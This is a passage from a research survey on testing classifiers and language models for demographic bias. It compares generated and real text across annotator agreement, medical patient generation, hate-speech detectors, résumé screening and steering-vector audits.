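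Moderate agreement is common in this field. The linguists who labelled COUNTER's generated posts had kappas between 0.40 and 0.54. *ToxiGen* reports a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) of 0.46 for toxicity ratings. All three raters agreed on only 55% of the statements.

### What label errors do to a gap

Label errors can shrink the measured gap between groups. Suppose 40% of one group's texts are stereotyped and 20% of another's. In both groups, a rater misses 20% of the stereotyped texts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The rater will report 38% and 24%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. Two raters with these error rates would have a kappa of about 0.48 if they made their mistakes independently and the groups were the same size.

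Labeling errors can also create a gap between groups. For example, a perfect classifier might be tested on 100 posts from each of two groups, where 80 of group A's posts and 10 of group B's break the rules. In both groups, the raters mislabel one in ten violating posts as harmless.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that raters label harmless | 20 + 8 = 28 | 90 + 1 = 91 |
| Of those, posts the classifier flags | 8 | 1 |
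| Apparent false positive rate | 0.29 | 0.01 |

The equalized odds difference would be about 0.27, even though the classifier made no mistakes and the raters treated both groups alike. If both groups had the same mix of violating and harmless posts, the false positive rates would be equal. The raters' errors don't affect the demographic parity difference, which doesn't use the labels.

Kappa doesn't show which of these problems a test has, or whether the labels are right. Two raters who both mistake a dialect for hostility can agree perfectly while mislabelling one group's posts. Calculating the gap separately from each rater's labels is a useful extra check. If it is 0.20 with one rater's labels and 0.05 with the other's, the result depends mostly on who did the labelling.

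### Checking the label after an edit

When a language model edits a text, judges have to decide whether the correct label has changed. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had GPT-4o remove patterns that a classifier might rely on, such as words for religions and races in online comments. A second model rejected edits that seemed to change the label. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites and found that 94 had kept their label: 49 of 50 comments, and 45 of 50 examples from a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The other five in that task were borderline, such as one where "never" had become "rarely".

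This is a good result, but it applies only to rewrites that had already passed the model's check. Only one reviewer checked the sample, so agreement between reviewers could not be measured. The sample contained only five rewrites for each pattern, too few to show whether errors are concentrated in one group. If 30% of the rewrites that removed religious words had the wrong label, there would still be a 17% chance that all five in the sample had the right one.

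Earlier models were much worse at controlling the label. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) gave them the opposite task of reversing a text's label with as few changes as possible, for example by making a sexist sentence harmless. Two of the researchers labelled 600 edits by three models, agreeing with kappas of 0.67 for sexism and 0.76 for hate speech. The label hadn't changed in 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate-speech edits. One model turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into a claim that men are less willing, which is just as sexist.

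ChatGPT failed less often, in 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate-speech edits, but it changed far more of the text. Its edits to the sexism data changed about 12 words or word pieces on average, compared with between two and three for human edits. For hate speech, classifiers trained on the human edits did best on new datasets. The study doesn't show how often people fail at the task, because earlier projects had removed the invalid human edits.

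The researchers labelled the edits without seeing the originals. This is worth copying in tests that require the label to stay the same, because a judge who sees both versions may assume the label hasn't changed.

A text can have the right label and still not test what it was written to test. *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write examples, each meant to test one ability of a hate-speech detector, such as recognising that a group has reclaimed a slur. One example for that ability is "I love being a proud trans individual!" It is correctly labelled as harmless, but it contains no slur, so a detector that wrongly flags every reclaimed slur would still pass.

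Another example, labeled "non-hate", was supposed to contain abuse of a group that isn't protected. It calls for the eradication of heterosexuals, whom many hate-speech rules do protect. An automatic filter that removed about a fifth of the generated texts kept both examples. A crowd worker asked to look for a slur could easily notice that the first example lacks one, but judging the second example's label requires knowing the rules.

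### Who should judge

Almost any fluent reader can judge whether a text reads well, and people trained in a site's rules can judge whether it breaks them. Judgments about whether it insults a group or misrepresents how its members write depend more on who is reading.

*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings by members of the targeted group with those by outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asians as less toxic than members did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. A panel of outsiders could therefore label posts about one group too leniently and posts about another too strictly. A classifier that matched members' judgements exactly could then show a gap between groups when tested against the panel's labels.

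*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tested whether raters' backgrounds help explain why their ratings of toxicity and hate speech are polarized. Ethnicity and gender consistently did, even when few raters came from the group in question.

A tester needs several judges from each group and should report how much they disagree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) objects that even comparing insiders with outsiders treats a community as if it had a single opinion, and predicts low agreement within communities about posts that contain slurs.

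Published datasets often make it impossible to check whether raters from different demographic groups judged a text differently. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that more than half of them (78) give no demographic information about their annotators. Most also merge the ratings for each text into one label, often by majority vote. A single label makes sense when raters are applying a written rule with one intended meaning, but it hides disagreement when the question is how people experience a text. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists one alternative, a toxicity dataset with separate pools of African American, LGBTQ and general US raters.

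In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) defend using a more uniform panel of raters. They had 23 models write about 650,000 stories in ten languages, each about a character with one specified attribute. In these stories, 1,580 pairs of attributes appeared together unusually often, such as high income and being Jewish. The researchers asked 247 people in the UK, 89.9% of them white, whether each pairing reinforced a harmful stereotype. They argue that raters from around the world would have given polarised scores that blurred the results, but accept that their panel will have missed some stereotypes unfamiliar in Britain.

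Each link received about eight ratings, so on average fewer than one came from someone who wasn't white. The researchers used the median, which a single dissenting rating can hardly change. This method may be acceptable for finding stereotypes that most people in Britain recognise, but it is a poor way to find out whether texts caricature an ethnic minority.

The panel also answered a separate question about whether each pattern was common in real life. Separating the questions makes sense because a pattern can be both real and harmful. Low income and little education often go together, but a generator that always portrays poor people as uneducated still reinforces a stigma.

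Judges' answers about real life only record what the judges believe, even when they belong to the group in question. A Muslim woman can judge whether a post seems realistic to her, but she is unlikely to know what share of other Muslim women's posts mention a hijab.

### Using a model as the judge

Testers increasingly use language models as judges because they cost much less than people. Le Jeune and colleagues asked the same 23 models the questions they had asked the human panel. The models' average ratings of harm had a rank correlation of 0.62 with people's, so models and people broadly agreed about which links were more harmful.

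When the researchers divided the links into harmful and benign, people and models agreed on 77% of them. But the panel rated only about 15% of the links as harmful, so a judge who called every link benign would have agreed with the panel about 85% of the time. Individual models ranged from 61% to 85%, so none clearly did better than that. Kappa would have been more informative because it corrects for chance agreement.

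The models also rated stereotypes about religion, age, income, education and immigration as less harmful than people did, by 0.13 to 0.31 points on a five-point scale, and those about gender as 0.12 points more harmful. These differences are small, but a tester who used a model to compare attributes would slightly underestimate the harm of religious stereotypes and overestimate that of gender stereotypes. Part of the difference may come from the human panel, which had its own limits.

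Using several models wouldn't necessarily correct this, because models from different companies showed a similar pattern and disagreed with one another less than people did. Education, employment and income were also among the attributes for which the models produced the most harmful links and underrated the harm most. A generator that checks its own posts is therefore likely to miss some of the stereotypes it writes most often.

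PersonaHate used a panel of six automatic judges (four language models and two moderation tools) and labelled a text as hate speech if at least four of them agreed that it was. On 400 texts, these labels matched the majority of three human annotators 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was only 0.41, which could suggest that the panel is more reliable than a person.

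Most of the matches, however, came from easy texts. All three annotators agreed on 281 of the 400 texts, and the automatic labels matched 276 of those. Given the overall figure, the labels must have matched the human majority on only 72 of the other 119, or 61%, where guessing would give 50%. Borderline texts matter most in a bias test because a group cue is most likely to change a classifier's decision on them. The four language models on the panel had also generated some of the texts in the collection, so they were sometimes judging their own writing.

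A judge can also distort a test by rejecting good texts. In Ravuru and Srivastava's study, the model that checked the rewrites had earlier been tested on sentence pairs chosen because people disagree about them. It accepted about 16% of wrong labels and rejected about 27% of correct ones. If a model judge rejects more of one group's valid posts because it handles their dialect poorly, the remaining posts will be unusually easy for a classifier, and the test may miss a bias against that dialect. Human judges should therefore read a sample of both rejected and accepted texts from each group.

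## Comparing invented text with real records and real use

Testers need records about a demographic group, or a sample of its own writing, to know how often a set of texts should mention a police stop or a particular disease, because human judges can't tell them. Even a set with the right proportions may poorly predict how a classifier behaves in use, so testers also need to check whether a bias they measured on invented text appears on real text and in the setting where people use the classifier.

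Health is a good field for comparing invented text with real records because published statistics show how common diseases are in different demographic groups. Testing for bias in this field is hard, though, because the correct answer sometimes depends on the patient's group.

### When the right answer depends on the group

Suppose a disease affects 1 in 100 people in group A and 1 in 300 in group B, and a symptom is 20 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. Among patients with the symptom, about 17% in group A and 6% in group B have the disease. If a clinic tests everyone whose risk is above 10%, changing a patient's group from A to B should change the answer from "test" to "don't test", and a flip rate would count that correct change as bias.

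Exaggerating the same difference does harm. If a symptom is 60 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, the risk for group B patients with the symptom is also about 17%, so patients with the symptom in both groups should get the test. A model that put the rate in group B at 1 in 3,000 would estimate their risk at 2%, and they would not get the test.

A tester can have experts decide the correct answer separately for each group, or use only cases where the correct answer is the same for every group. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) used the second method in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*. They chose 19 teaching cases written by medical experts, and left out cases such as lower abdominal pain, where doctors should consider different causes in men and women. They changed only the patient's gender and race or ethnicity, and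 asked GPT-4 for a ranked list of likely diagnoses, running each prompt 25 times.

In 7 of the 19 cases, the rank of the correct diagnosis changed significantly with the patient's group. In one case, the patient was a sexually active teenager with a sore throat caused by infectious mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked that diagnosis first in every run for white patients, but in only 42 of 50 runs for Black men and 32 of 50 each for Hispanic and Asian men. In the other runs for these men, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first.

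Real differences in disease rates don't seem to fully justify this. GPT-4 didn't consistently do better on a disease for the groups that get it more often, as it would have if it were using real rates sensibly. Zack and colleagues do concede that an expert's list might vary somewhat by group even in these cases.

### Generated patients and real disease rates

In the same study, the researchers also had GPT-4 write short descriptions of invented patients with each of 18 conditions. For each condition, they ran ten prompts 100 times each, which gave 1,000 patients, and compared the patients' demographics with published US figures.

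GPT-4 greatly exaggerated some real differences between demographic groups. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry, but GPT-4 made the patient Black in 966 of 1,000 descriptions and a Black woman in 810. Rheumatoid arthritis and multiple sclerosis are also more common in women. Where GPT-4 gave a gender, women made up 97% of the patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 96% of those with multiple sclerosis.

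Other differences have little basis in the records. COVID-19 and colon cancer affect men and women at similar rates, but GPT-4 wrote mostly about men. It also generally described too few Hispanic and Asian patients, except with hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where it described too many.

An error in a group's share of patients can imply a larger error in its risk. If a group makes up 20% of the population and 40% of the patients, its members are about 2.7 times as likely as other people to have the disease. If a generator raises the group's share of patients to 60%, its members appear to be six times as likely to have it.

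For a bias test, the more immediate problem is the shortage of patients from outside the overrepresented group. A tester who used the sarcoidosis descriptions to measure how often a classifier detects the disease would have only 34 patients who weren't identifiably Black. If the detection rate were near 80%, its standard error would be about 7 percentage points for those patients and about 1 point for the Black patients. The tester can avoid this shortage by fixing the number of patients from each group in advance, but the generator may still describe each group's symptoms or lives in stereotyped ways.

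Telling GPT-4 to consider how common the disease was in each group barely changed the demographic proportions in its output. When it was told to avoid bias, it overrepresented women and Black patients for every disease.

In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason before answering. With 1,000 patients per condition, even modest errors are statistically significant, so they also counted the conditions in which some group's share was off by more than 20 percentage points.

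| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions with a race more than 20 points off | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with gender more than 20 points off | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Median error in the share of Black patients | +15 points | +44 points | +31 points |

The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, whose main prompts didn't specify a country. The newer prompts specified the United States, which should have made it easier to match US figures. Both newer models are now well behind the best ones, but reasoning didn't solve the problem. In a sample of 20 descriptions, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning contained phrases such as "more prevalent in" to justify the choice of patient, but no rates.

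Docking and colleagues suggest that the models may be writing a typical patient each time instead of a representative sample. This fits the results for gender, where the models consistently exaggerated the majority gender's share, but it fits the results for race less well. White people are the largest group in the United States and probably among patients with most of these conditions, so a model that always chose the most common patient would usually write too many white patients, but both models typically wrote too few.

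The real records also have to come from the right population. Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, used two GPT models to generate 250 fictional UK patients each and compared them with the 2021 census of England and Wales. Both sets differed from the census in age, sex and ethnicity, and lacked very young and older people. A hospital's patients are usually older than the general population, so the lack of older people would also be a problem in a medical test, and even a set that matched the census could be wrong for one.

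### Generated and human accounts of depression

Disease statistics can't show whether a generator writes like the people in a group. *Towards Algorithmic Fidelity* (Mori, Ignat and colleagues, 2024) compares generated and human accounts of what causes stress for depressed people of different races and genders. GPT-3 wrote 3,120 texts as a depressed man or woman who was Asian, African American, Hispanic or white. Each text was a blog post, a Reddit post or a conversation with a therapist. The human texts were 2,607 answers that patients with depression or psychosis gave when asked about the biggest source of stress in their lives.

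They used a topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to appear together, to look for differences between groups. They then checked the direction of each difference against published research on the patients' answers and on other people with depression.

| Difference in the generated texts | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Women mention health and relationships more than men | Same direction |
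| African Americans mention health more than other groups | Same direction |
| Asian people mention school more than other groups | Same direction |
| Men mention money more than women | Opposite direction |
| Hispanic people use more social words than African Americans | Opposite direction |
| African Americans mention racism and police violence more | No such topic in the patients' answers |

The generator could match the direction of a difference and still get its size wrong. Mori and colleagues didn't have the human texts broken down by group, so they couldn't tell an accurate difference from an exaggerated one. The words themselves show signs of exaggeration. The main keywords for the generated topic of school included "asian", "succeed", "expect" and "pressur", while the keywords in the patients' answers included "friends", "program" and "dissertation".

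The topic of police violence is harder to judge because it could be a stereotype or a real concern that the human data were too sparse to reveal. Only 221 of the patients were Black. If 10% of them had written about the police, that would be 22 answers, less than 1% of the whole set, and a topic model with 25 topics could easily miss them. African Americans made up a quarter of the fictional authors, so the same share would have been much easier to detect. Mori and colleagues cite another study that links hostile encounters with police to depressed mood and anxiety.

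The generated texts also never mentioned suicide or self-harm, perhaps because of restrictions on the model, although real texts about depression often do. A classifier meant to identify people at risk could therefore pass a bias test on such texts without processing the words that matter most.

### Real and synthetic cases in one test

Using invented and real text in the same test allows a more direct comparison. A team led by Mahmud Omar did this with 1,000 emergency department cases. According to TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare*, half were real and half were synthetic. The researchers presented each case in 32 versions, one with no demographic label and 31 with different labels, and collected about 1.7 million recommendations from nine language models.

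Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models' recommendations changed with a patient's demographic label even when the clinical details stayed the same. The models recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients labeled high-income, and no further testing more often for those labeled low-income. They more often directed patients labeled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments.

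Published accounts differ on the baseline used to measure how often the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients. TechTarget reports that the models recommended them six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports six to seven times more often than for other groups. The comparison with other groups shows only that the models treated the groups differently. The comparison with clinical need also requires a judgement about what each patient needed, which is harder when the right answer may depend on the group.

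These accounts combine synthetic and real cases, so we can't tell from them whether the two kinds gave the same result. If the gap were 8 percentage points in the synthetic cases and 2 in the real ones, a combined gap of 5 would be wrong for both.

The team added the demographic labels to the real cases too, so each patient's medical history was real but the identity wasn't. Even perfect agreement would therefore show only that invented clinical details are a good substitute for real ones, not that a stated label has the same effect as the many indirect cues in a real patient's notes. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) studied such cues using real emergency records. It tested 32 characteristics that could stand in for a patient's background, each in a positive and a negative version, and found discrimination through them.

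The team has since tested newer models with synthetic cases alone. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 500 emergency cases that doctors had checked and found that its decisions varied with the patient's label at least as much as GPT-4o's.

### Hate-speech detectors on human and generated text

*HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran the same eight hate-speech detectors on text by people and by language models. Six models wrote positive and negative texts about 34 groups, sometimes from prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. Three researchers labelled the results, and 7,838 texts remained after they removed refusals. The human-written texts came from an existing collection of Reddit, Twitter and YouTube posts that uses the same list of groups.

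The detectors generally scored higher on generated text than on human text. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses hate speech or flags harmless text. Perspective, Google's toxicity service, scored 0.68 on human text and 0.82 on generated text overall, but only 0.62 on text by GPT-4.

Which groups Perspective handled best also changed.

| Group the text is about | F1 on human text | F1 on generated text |
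|---|---|---|
| Bisexual people | 0.847 | 0.751 |
| Lesbians | 0.836 | 0.675 |
| Gay people | 0.804 | 0.667 |
| Straight people | 0.757 | 0.834 |

Perspective did worst of the four on human-written texts about straight people, but best on generated ones. A tester with only the generated texts would conclude that Perspective works less well for gay people than for straight people, while a tester with only the human texts would conclude the opposite.

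The gap of 0.167 between straight and gay people in the generated texts is unlikely to be due to chance. With about 230 generated texts per group, a score near 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. The gap of 0.047 in the opposite direction in the human-written texts is less certain.

The two sets had different labellers as well as different writers, and each group's share of hateful texts may also differ between them, which affects F1. F1 doesn't show whether Perspective was too strict or too lenient. Because the groups are the subjects or targets of the texts, the results don't measure how Perspective treats posts written by gay or straight people.

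Part of the change probably comes from the generators' wording. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. Perspective correctly classified only 46% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 82% of GPT-3.5's. A tester who changed generators could therefore mistake an increase in profanity for a fault in the detector.

Generated text was a fair guide to which detectors were more accurate overall, even though it was a poor guide to which groups Perspective served worst. Ranking all eight detectors by overall F1 gives nearly the same order on human and generated text, with a rank correlation of 0.83. TweetHate came first on both, and one version of the Detoxify detector came last.

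### Short tests and realistic tasks

Text can also be unrealistic because the task it belongs to is artificial. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) asked whether short, artificial bias tests predict bias in tasks closer to everyday use. They tested seven language models and looked only at links between gender and occupation.

One of the short tests used sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and measured whether a model was less likely to identify whom "he" or "she" referred to when the answer went against a stereotype. Another gave the model an unfinished phrase such as "accountant is" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about children who grow up to have a given job, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and reading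 exercises for people learning English.

The model that was least biased on the short tests was also the least biased on a realistic task no more often than expected by chance. Results on one realistic task didn't predict results on another well either, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories might still write stereotyped user profiles.

With only seven models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. A rank correlation between seven pairs of scores has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. The study also tested writing rather than classification. The short tests might do better with classification, where the output is a single decision. Still, these results provide no evidence that the short tests predict anything, and anyone who wants to rely on one should have such evidence.

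There is a similar warning from medicine. The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* describes a study of ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text. Xie and colleagues found little bias in the model itself, but they found demographic disparities in outcomes when they applied it to real-world data.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that the prompt surrounding a résumé can determine whether a hiring test detects bias. They put names that signal race and gender on real résumés from information technology workers, then asked models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

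With a simple prompt, the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. In every model and setting where bias emerged, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

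The added context may have created the preference or exposed one that was already there. Suppose a model always adds 0.5 to the log-odds of "yes" for one group. If it interviews 98% of the other candidates, the favoured group's rate is 98.8%, a gap of less than one point. If a stricter instruction lowers the rate for the others to 50%, the favoured group's rate is 62%, a gap of 12 points. Comparing log-odds as well as interview rates would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, a tester who used only the simple prompt would have approved a system that treats candidates unequally in use.

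The models also reacted to subtler cues. When the researchers replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network, naming a historically Black college such as Morehouse rather than a mostly white one such as Emory could produce bias. The neutral justifications in the models' written reasoning didn't reveal this bias.

### Changing the group inside the model

Every test so far conveys the group through text, so it depends on finding the right words. A tester with access to the model's internal state can instead change how the model represents the text. A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and some concepts correspond roughly to a direction in them. Moving the activations along the direction for gender, for example, makes the model treat a text as more masculine or more feminine without changing a word.

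Karvonen and Marks used invented text to remove bias. They ran open models on the invented scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction for race and another for gender. While the model judged a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the groups along each direction. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also reduced the bias from college names, which suggests that the models had been inferring race from them. The directions found in invented scenarios thus worked on real résumés.

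Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, use the same idea to measure bias. They first remove any sign of the group that the model has picked up from the text, then add a controlled amount back:

h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

Here h is the activation for a text, v is the direction for the group, and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. ρ is the activation's starting distance from a neutral point along that direction. λ sets the new position, from −1 (for example, masculine) to 1 (feminine). The researchers try 11 values of λ and record the model's output for each. The slope of the output against λ is the model's sensitivity to the group.

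They applied this to small open models in four simulated tasks. In one, the model had to convict or acquit a defendant based only on a sentence the defendant had said. The text tests changed the sentence's dialect or the speaker's stated race. For the internal test, they derived one direction for race from texts in two dialects and another from texts in which people wrote as themselves and as someone of another race. The table shows how much each change raised the conviction rate for Black defendants compared with white ones, in percentage points. A negative number means it lowered the rate.

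| Model | Dialect in the text | Race stated in the text | Internal, from dialects | Internal, from identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul 7B | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

Changing the dialect made little difference, and stating the race strongly favoured Black defendants. But the internal test showed a bias against Black defendants in all four models, including Saul, a model trained on legal documents. This may be because the models have learned to be lenient when a text mentions race, but still associate the concept of being Black with guilt.

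The text tests also missed a bias in a second task, credit scoring with 1,000 real applicant profiles. Stating the applicant's gender changed Llama's estimate of bad credit by only 0.7 percentage points, while the internal test found that Llama rated men about 5 points worse than women. To see whether this was a real risk, Cyberey and colleagues replaced the stated gender with first names. The gap was 4.3 points with names given only to boys or only to girls, and 1.3 points with all names for which at least 90% of bearers are the same sex. The internal test had therefore detected a bias that ordinary text could trigger, although names given to only one sex may also be rarer or unusual in other ways.

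Both kinds of test found little bias on university admissions and medical questions, so the method doesn't find bias everywhere. The method also left the rest of the credit decision almost unchanged. The share of variation explained by factors such as savings or credit history changed by at most 0.01, compared with up to 0.07 when the researchers added names.

Its main weakness is that the directions come from text. Cyberey and colleagues derived their gender direction from sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect gender stereotypes. Moving along it may change both a person's gender and how stereotypically feminine they seem, so the stereotypes could reappear inside the model, where nobody can read them. Using the identity texts instead is only a partial check, because people also stereotype when they write as someone of another race. For Saul, changing the source of the direction reduced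 the measured bias from 19.7 points to 4.6.

The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. The researchers scaled λ to a separate set of texts, and a real applicant's file may signal gender much more weakly than λ = 1 does. The slope measures how much a model would react to a strong signal, not how often real texts contain one. The method assumes that a concept as complicated as race lies along a single straight line. It also can't be used on a commercial model whose owner doesn't share its internals.

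### Testing one classifier on both kinds of text

The most useful evidence would come from running the same classifier on real and generated texts from the same groups. The testers would ask people to donate posts and their demographic details, as Saldivar and colleagues did for CVs. For each donated post, a language model would use the donor's profile to write another on the same subject. The same annotators would label both sets of posts without knowing which were real. The testers would then compare the classifier's gap between groups on the generated posts with its gap on the real ones.

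Such a study would need many donors because it compares two gaps, each with its own error. If the classifier flags about 10% of harmless posts, and each group has 1,000 donors with one real and one generated harmless post per donor, the difference between the two gaps would have a margin of error of up to about 3.7 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points could take about 3,500 donors per group. The margin would be smaller if the classifier tended to make the same decision on a donor's real and generated posts.

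A third set of posts, made by changing only a name or a stated group in the donated posts, would help to explain any disagreement. If the gap on these edited posts matched the gap between real authors, simple edits would be enough to test that classifier. If the gap between real authors were larger, the classifier would probably be reacting to dialect, subject or other cues that the edits left unchanged.

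Several studies have parts of this design. Shen and colleagues used the same detectors on real and invented text, but the groups were the targets. Omar's team used real and synthetic cases, but assigned the same invented identities to both. Alizadeh and colleagues compared fictional accounts on X with real ones, but their models guessed each writer's demographics rather than judging the posts.

Testing one classifier would show only whether generated posts gave the right gap for that classifier. To find out whether generated posts can identify the fairer of two classifiers, the testers would have to repeat the comparison with perhaps a dozen or more classifiers, using each one's real prompt and threshold. They could run every classifier on the same posts, so they would not need new donors.
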